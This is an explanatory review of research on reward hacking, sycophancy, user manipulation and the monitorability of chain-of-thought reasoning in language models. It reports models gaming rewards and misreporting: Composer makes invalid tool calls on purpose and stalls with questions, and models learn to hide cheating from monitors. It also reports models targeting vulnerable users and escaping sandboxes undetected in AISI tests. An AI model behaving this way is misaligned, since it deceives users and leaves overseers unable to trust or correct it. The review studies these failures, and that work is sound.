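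The researchers also tried to catch the wrong answers with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on the researchers' own model. One possible reason is that their model had no internal record that its answers were wrong. A model that has learned to write programs that pass easy tests may not represent whether those programs are correct.

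### The dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the passage, they could not check claims about the story.

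The model being trained saw little of each passage either, because the code cut passages off at about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. If a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise it, the model can only improve its score by sounding better.

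They then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Apparently, when both models had enough information, it was easier to earn reward by being right than by being persuasive.

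According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check a long passage for every answer either. They also pointed to an earlier study in which human judges couldn't read the whole story. The critics answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentioned the restriction.

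The reply has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so an evaluator with three minutes could read perhaps a fifth of it. But that evaluator can still look up a quotation or search for a name, which a reward model without the passage can't do. In Lang and colleagues' terms, this reward model gives a true claim and an invented one the same score if they are equally well written. Many developers train on hurried judgements, but few would deliberately train on judgements from someone who hadn't seen the material.

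Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their criticism doesn't show how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very convincing when it is wrong. They also didn't rerun the setting that produced the 24.1-point rise, although the reward model in that setting had the same blind spot.

They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their own follow-up run doesn't support this. That run used the shortened passages again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The change of model or the added reasoning may therefore have been enough to remove it. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow. It excludes cases where reward rises while accuracy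 stays flat, although Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness barely changed.

This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and the critics didn't retrain this model. The most obvious cause of programs that pass only easy tests is still the reward, which required passing only two easy tests.

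The dispute doesn't change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even with the passage in front of them. It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF, with a judge who has the relevant material during training, would have the same effect. The reading experiment is weak evidence on that question, though it is good evidence of what happens when the judge can't check the answers.

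### Approval from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a learner for misleading people. They distinguish between feedback from paid annotators, which Wen and colleagues were trying to imitate, and feedback that users give while using a product. Annotators follow guidelines, and a developer can give them more time or better information, whereas users choose whether to press a feedback button.

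Users can also approve of an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20 of 100 sampled answers, and 10 of those 20 are among the 25 highest-scoring answers. Training the model to write answers like the top 25 would double its rate of agreement, from 20% to 40%. This can happen even if sycophantic answers score badly on average, since the other 10 could have the lowest scores.

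One well-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't publish separate tests of each change, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

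User approval also played a part in the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. If a developer trains a model on users' approval and then uses approval to decide whether to release it, the developer is checking the model with a measure the model may have learned to exploit.

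Unlike the person with the silent log, these users could read every word of the answers, but they couldn't see whether following the advice would turn out well.

### A controlled test at Meta

Meta has published a cleaner comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

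In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on hearts, and the aggressive version received 28% more. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. If that was the starting rate here, a 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10.

The helpfulness and safety scores both fell. The aggressive version, which had the 28% gain, lost more helpfulness than the moderate one, and their safety scores fell by similar amounts. Han and colleagues' summary of the results as an increase of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is therefore generous. But both scores come from other reward models, so the drops don't directly show that users were worse off.

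The most visible change in the answers was a more positive and bubbly tone. When the researchers pushed training too far, the model started ending its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, and the model had learned to produce messages that get one. The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate.

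Before this training, the heart predictions seemed reliable because they had a 0.95 correlation with the number of hearts users actually gave across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had been trained to get hearts. A measure can closely track users' reactions to models that weren't trained on it and still reward a pointless goodbye once a model is.

### Finding the users who are easiest to mislead

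Average approval can hide the manipulation of a small group of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

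This would be hard for an overseer to notice. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The users were simulated, and real people may be harder to sort by vulnerability. But a deployed chatbot has far more conversations to learn from, and people often tell it a lot about themselves.

### Avoiding a bad score

A deployed model can also exploit the way a company turns users' behaviour into rewards. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor retrains its programming model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

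Cursor's model, Composer, calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Trying has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

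Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A learner's questions usually help its overseer, and a user who saw one of these might well have thought the model was being careful. Cursor noticed that the edit rate was falling and changed the reward. Without that change, the rate would have kept falling.

Neither trick shows that Composer misled its users about the quality of its work. The broken calls exploited a gap in Cursor's data, much as the assistant in the CUDA example exploited a silent log. In both cases the learner did better by leaving no evidence of failure than by risking a visible failure.

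Jackson and colleagues argue that training with real users makes reward hacking easier to catch, because users are trying to get something done and will notice when the model's work fails. In one live test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies after this kind of training. The argument is strongest for software, where users soon notice a crash. It is weaker for a security flaw that nobody finds for a year, or for advice about whether to leave a job.

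The company expects its feedback to become less frequent but clearer as the model takes on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work instead of individual edits. A developer could test whether this helps by asking users to rate an answer when they receive it and again once they know how well it worked. If training raised the first rating but not the second, the model would have learned to look good without becoming more useful.

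## What happens to a model's written reasoning when training rewards how it reads?

Cursor discovered Composer's tricks by watching what the model did. When a language model writes a chain of thought before it acts, an overseer can also read what it is about to try. But if training rewards the model for how that text reads, the text can stay clear while becoming worse evidence of what the model is doing.

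### Why reasoning can give a model away

Suppose a model is rewarded for writing a program that passes two tests it can see. It could solve the problem or write a program that just returns the two expected answers. If it considers the shortcut in its chain of thought, an overseer can spot the plan before the model writes any code.

The overseer is usually another language model, called a *monitor*, because there is too much text for people to read. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well we can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone.

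A model often needs to write out its reasoning because it can do only so much computation for each word it produces. On a hard problem, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models have more trouble evading monitors when a task requires written computation. But the text isn't a full record. The paper also cites experiments in which a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer and the model never mentioned the hint.

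In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe reading a model's reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to oversee it, and warn that it may be fragile. Rewarding how the reasoning reads could make it less useful to overseers. Suppose an honest program passes the tests 30% of the time and a shortcut always passes. The model gets 1 point for passing and loses 1 point if its reasoning reveals the shortcut. It then averages 0.3 points for honest programs, 0 for shortcuts it reveals and 1 for shortcuts it hides, so training favors hiding the shortcut.

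| Strategy | Expected reward without the penalty | Expected reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Take the shortcut and say so | 1 | 0 |
| Take the shortcut and don't say so | 1 | 1 |

The penalty makes honesty better than open cheating, but hidden cheating is still the best option. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it never applies to hidden cheating. Honesty would be the best option if the monitor caught hidden cheating more than 70% of the time, or if the model couldn't take the shortcut without writing about it. So the same penalty can change the model's behaviour, its text or both, depending on what the model can do.

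### Rewarding a readable style

A developer can reward readable reasoning without judging what it reveals. DeepSeek-R1's training did this by rewarding the model for keeping to one language, with little loss of performance. A model can describe a shortcut as easily in good English as in a mixture of languages, so this kind of reward gives it no particular incentive to omit the shortcut or to disclose it.

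In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning how easily an unaided person could follow it, and on coverage, meaning how fully it accounted for the final answer. Across three tasks and three training rewards, coverage ranged from 0.8 to 3.3, but average legibility was always above 3.9, so these models didn't need a reward for clearer prose.

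A possible danger is that style rewards teach a model to control its written reasoning on request. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models were surprisingly bad at this, and called the finding good news because such models might also struggle to hide things from a monitor. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, then trained open-source models on examples of reasoning that followed instructions, such as ending with a particular phrase. In early results, the models became meaningfully better at following such instructions. This is only indirect evidence about style rewards, because the models learned from examples of obeying explicit requests rather than from rewards for style.

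### Penalising what a monitor flags

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested a more direct form of legibility pressure on models that wrote code. A monitor that could read the models' reasoning caught reward hacking better than one that saw only their actions and outputs. But when the researchers added such a monitor to the training reward, the visible evidence of hacking could disappear faster than the hacking, according to Zhou and Tao's summary in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026).

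Anwar and colleagues based one of their own tests on that experiment. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks, each with a flaw that the model could exploit:

- In programming, the reward depended on two visible tests, while a third, hidden test helped to reveal whether the program was a general solution.
- In mathematics, the reward counted any negative number as correct, along with the right answer.
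- In formal mathematics, the model had to translate a statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward required only that the translation compile, so a trivial statement would do.

The researchers used examples or hints to encourage the models to discover the first two flaws. They then compared training on the task reward alone with training that also rewarded the model when a monitor judged its reasoning honest. The monitor was about the same size as the model.

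With the monitor's reward, the programming model cheated less for about 400 steps. Then it learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. On the other two tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even under the task reward alone, when the model had nothing to gain from fooling it. The model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding the monitor's reward slowed the rise in cheating but made the reasoning even less informative.

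The AI judge's coverage ratings would have given a misleading picture of this:

| Training reward | Programming | Mathematics | Formal mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In programming and mathematics, training with the monitor's reward made the reasoning look more complete, which raised its coverage rating, but it also made the monitor less accurate at detecting cheating.

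A developer can't rely on the monitor's score to notice the problem either. Zhou and Tao trained a model on programming problems where the usual cheat was available from the start, and penalised it for settling on its final answer too early. They measured this by cutting off its reasoning partway, having a frozen copy of the model answer from there, and checking how often that answer matched the final one.

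They ran two versions of the penalty three times each, changing only the random seed between runs of the same version. The median penalised score ended at zero in all six runs. In three of them, 9% to 16% of the final programs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. In the other three, 88% to 94% did. The model in this second group had found ways to avoid the penalty while still cheating, and only the hidden tests distinguished the two groups.

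### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

The last row of the coverage table comes from a reward that Anwar and colleagues designed to keep reasoning tied to behaviour. It uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains of thought and outputs. Each one gets the score

ln P(output | prompt, its own reasoning) − ln(average of P(output | prompt, reasoning) over all 16)

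which the researchers then divide by the output's length.

With four chains of reasoning instead of 16, suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the score before adjusting for length is ln(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the score would be zero. Polished working followed by an unrelated negative number therefore gets a very low score, because other polished working would lead to that number just as often.

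With this term added to the other two rewards, the programming model stopped cheating during training, and the mathematics model never cheated. Cheating fell on the formal task but didn't disappear. The term doesn't require labels showing which outputs are cheats, but on the programming and mathematics tasks the monitor ended up about as accurate as with a reward that used them.

But reasoning can predict an output without revealing what the overseer wants to know. For example, it might reveal every variable name in a program without showing whether the program works. The term also uses the model's own probabilities, so it can reward reasoning that overseers can't understand.

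Anwar and colleagues tested this with simple equations. They rewarded a model for getting the right answer while making a monitor predict a wrong one. A model with 3 billion parameters fooled the monitor almost every time, but its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60% because it left out steps it needed. They then added the information term and trained it five more times. In one run, the model stopped fooling the monitor, and in three it partly succeeded at both aims. In the fifth, it failed at the equations and wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode. That run had by far the highest information score.

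A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, could fool the monitor while losing less accuracy than a smaller one. If a model has to write its steps down to get the right answer, hiding them lowers its accuracy, but that protection weakens as models improve. Anwar and colleagues largely restored the monitor's accuracy on the larger model by combining the information term with better instructions to the monitor.

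The researchers also told a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the information reward worked. The share of its chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26% or 55%, depending on the description. They conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, since a judge found deliberate attempts in only about 1% of cases. Given the jump in copying, that conclusion seems a little too reassuring.

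### When pressure on reasoning should be harmless

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) provide a method for predicting the effect of such rewards. According to Zhou and Tao, the method classes a reward on reasoning as aligned with, orthogonal to or in conflict with the reward on outcomes. A developer could apply it by imagining the reasoning that would earn the most outcome reward and asking whether the reward on reasoning would encourage it, have no effect on it or discourage it.

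| Relationship | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Rewarding each written step of a calculation that the model can't do in its head | The reasoning becomes more informative |
| Orthogonal | Rewarding a single language in a mathematical solution | The style changes, but the evidence remains |
| In conflict | Penalising any mention of a shortcut that the tests reward | The mention disappears, and the shortcut may stay |

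Kaufmann and colleagues' results on programming tasks fit the last row. When the rewards conflicted, the model could learn to stop discussing the unwanted behaviour while still doing it.

By this criterion, legibility pressure should be harmless when the model loses no reward by describing its highest-reward strategy. A monitor that is safe when the tests are thorough can therefore be harmful when there are only two easy ones. The harmful case resembles deceptive inflation.

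The test is hard to apply. In Anwar and colleagues' programming task, an honest program with an honest explanation would have earned every reward, so by that standard the rewards didn't conflict. Under pressure from the monitor, the model still ended up cheating and hiding it. A developer therefore has to consider which strategies the model is likely to find during training, as well as which one is best in principle. The developer also has to know whether the model can cheat on the outcome reward, and a developer who knew that would have less need for a monitor.

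### Rewarding only the output

After the 2025 experiment, OpenAI advised keeping monitors that judge the reasoning out of training and using only monitors that see the output. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can still make reasoning less honest. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Training also reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before a rewarded output, because the output depends on that reasoning.

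For example, suppose half of a model's chains of thought mention a shortcut, and the monitor accepts the outputs of 40% of those chains and 80% of the rest. If the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.6, and chains that don't mention the shortcut earn 0.2 more than that. Training therefore makes those chains more common, even though nobody has scored the reasoning.

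The paper proposes a remedy for each problem. In two of its three settings, the remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor without reducing performance.

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, an earlier version of this research by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), used a single task. The safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that the model probably needed little or no reasoning to carry out the hack, and could have learned habits specific to that task. That makes the first result weak evidence about harder problems. Zhou and Tao cite later work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which the effect carried over to other tasks.

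However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that rewarding answers that a program can verify sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor, without anyone aiming for it. Fu and colleagues note that such improvements depend strongly on the mix of training data. The soundness of the check may also matter. In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics task, the monitor's accuracy fell under the task reward alone, which the model received for wrong answers as long as they were negative.

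### Visible reasoning in late 2026

Changes unrelated to rewarding the text may matter even more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much a model can work out without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Both abilities make its written reasoning less useful to a monitor.

Models with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could do more without written reasoning. Developers try to reduce perplexity every time they train a new base model. Some changes in architecture also let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning, whereas in March OpenAI had found that this control fell quickly with more post-training. OpenAI calls the measures of both abilities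 imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and calls for all the leading developers to publish their figures.

AISI's tests of new models are consistent with this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties overseers rely on are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a wider audience, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures.

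Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out in normal use.

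AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what a model can reach. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Still, overseers must rely on watching actions when a model's reasoning is no longer informative, and these results suggest that watching actions is becoming less reliable too.

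OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which The Stack quotes, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI and lead author of the 2025 warning about fragility, said that monitoring reasoning "has no good substitute now".

### Whether to train the reasoning or leave it alone

The case for leaving a model's written reasoning out of the reward is that an overseer needs some evidence that training hasn't pushed the model to tidy it up. Once a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, a clean verdict could mean that the model has stopped cheating or that it has learned to cheat unnoticed. The six runs with a score of zero demonstrate this well. A monitor kept out of training can still detect behavior the developer didn't expect.

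Developers don't always manage to keep reasoning out of training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an OpenAI disclosure that the models grading some of its training runs could see the reasoning. Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI offered evidence that its mistake hadn't damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Limited exposure may therefore do little harm, though a grader that happens to see the reasoning probably puts less pressure on it than one that looks for misbehaviour in it.

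One reason to train a model's written reasoning is that leaving it alone doesn't preserve it. Output rewards can make it less honest, and better pretraining makes it less necessary. Developers also train models to reason more briefly to save money. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to do this for 200 steps, and an AI judge's monitorability rating on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained it with a version of their information reward that concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. This recovered 56% of the loss on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but it recovered only 24% of the loss on competition mathematics.

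They also tried to repair a model that had already learned to cheat on programming problems and fool a monitor. To stop it from inventing a private code for its reasoning, they penalised it for changing the outputs it produced from a given piece of reasoning.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really solved the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
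| Honest programs that it wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from less cheating rather than better detection, because the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. In this case, training changed the model's written reasoning and also improved its behaviour.

Fu and colleagues instead trained models to say what had influenced them. They built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one added a suggested answer or some pressure to deceive. In one method, the model learned from examples written by a copy of itself that was told to describe the influence. The other two methods used rewards from AI judges and guidance on the model's own attempts. All three generally made the models easier to monitor, but this is hard to measure because a model might have given the suggested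 answer without the suggestion.

Suppose a model gives a particular answer 80% of the time when the prompt suggests it and 20% of the time otherwise. The suggestion must then have caused at least three quarters of the answers that match it. If a monitor detects the suggestion's influence in 60% of the matching answers, it could be detecting anywhere from 47% to 80% of the ones the suggestion caused. Fu and colleagues report scores based on both limits. In one test, training raised the optimistic score by 12 points and lowered the pessimistic one by 6, so it isn't clear whether detection improved.

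The two positions are partly compatible, because a developer could use the information reward and still keep a separate monitor out of training. The information reward doesn't expose the model to a monitor's verdict, so it avoids the kind of pressure that did the most damage in the earlier experiments. Fu and colleagues' version with AI judges is riskier, because the model can learn to exploit the judges' mistakes.

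No one has yet tested either approach on a model like GPT-6 Astra. The programming model that Anwar and colleagues repaired had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had chosen the cheat, so they knew what to look for. If a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything, a reward for informative reasoning could lead it to solve the problem and then write an accurate account of its answer. That account could still help a monitor predict what the model will do, but it might not show how the model decided to do it.
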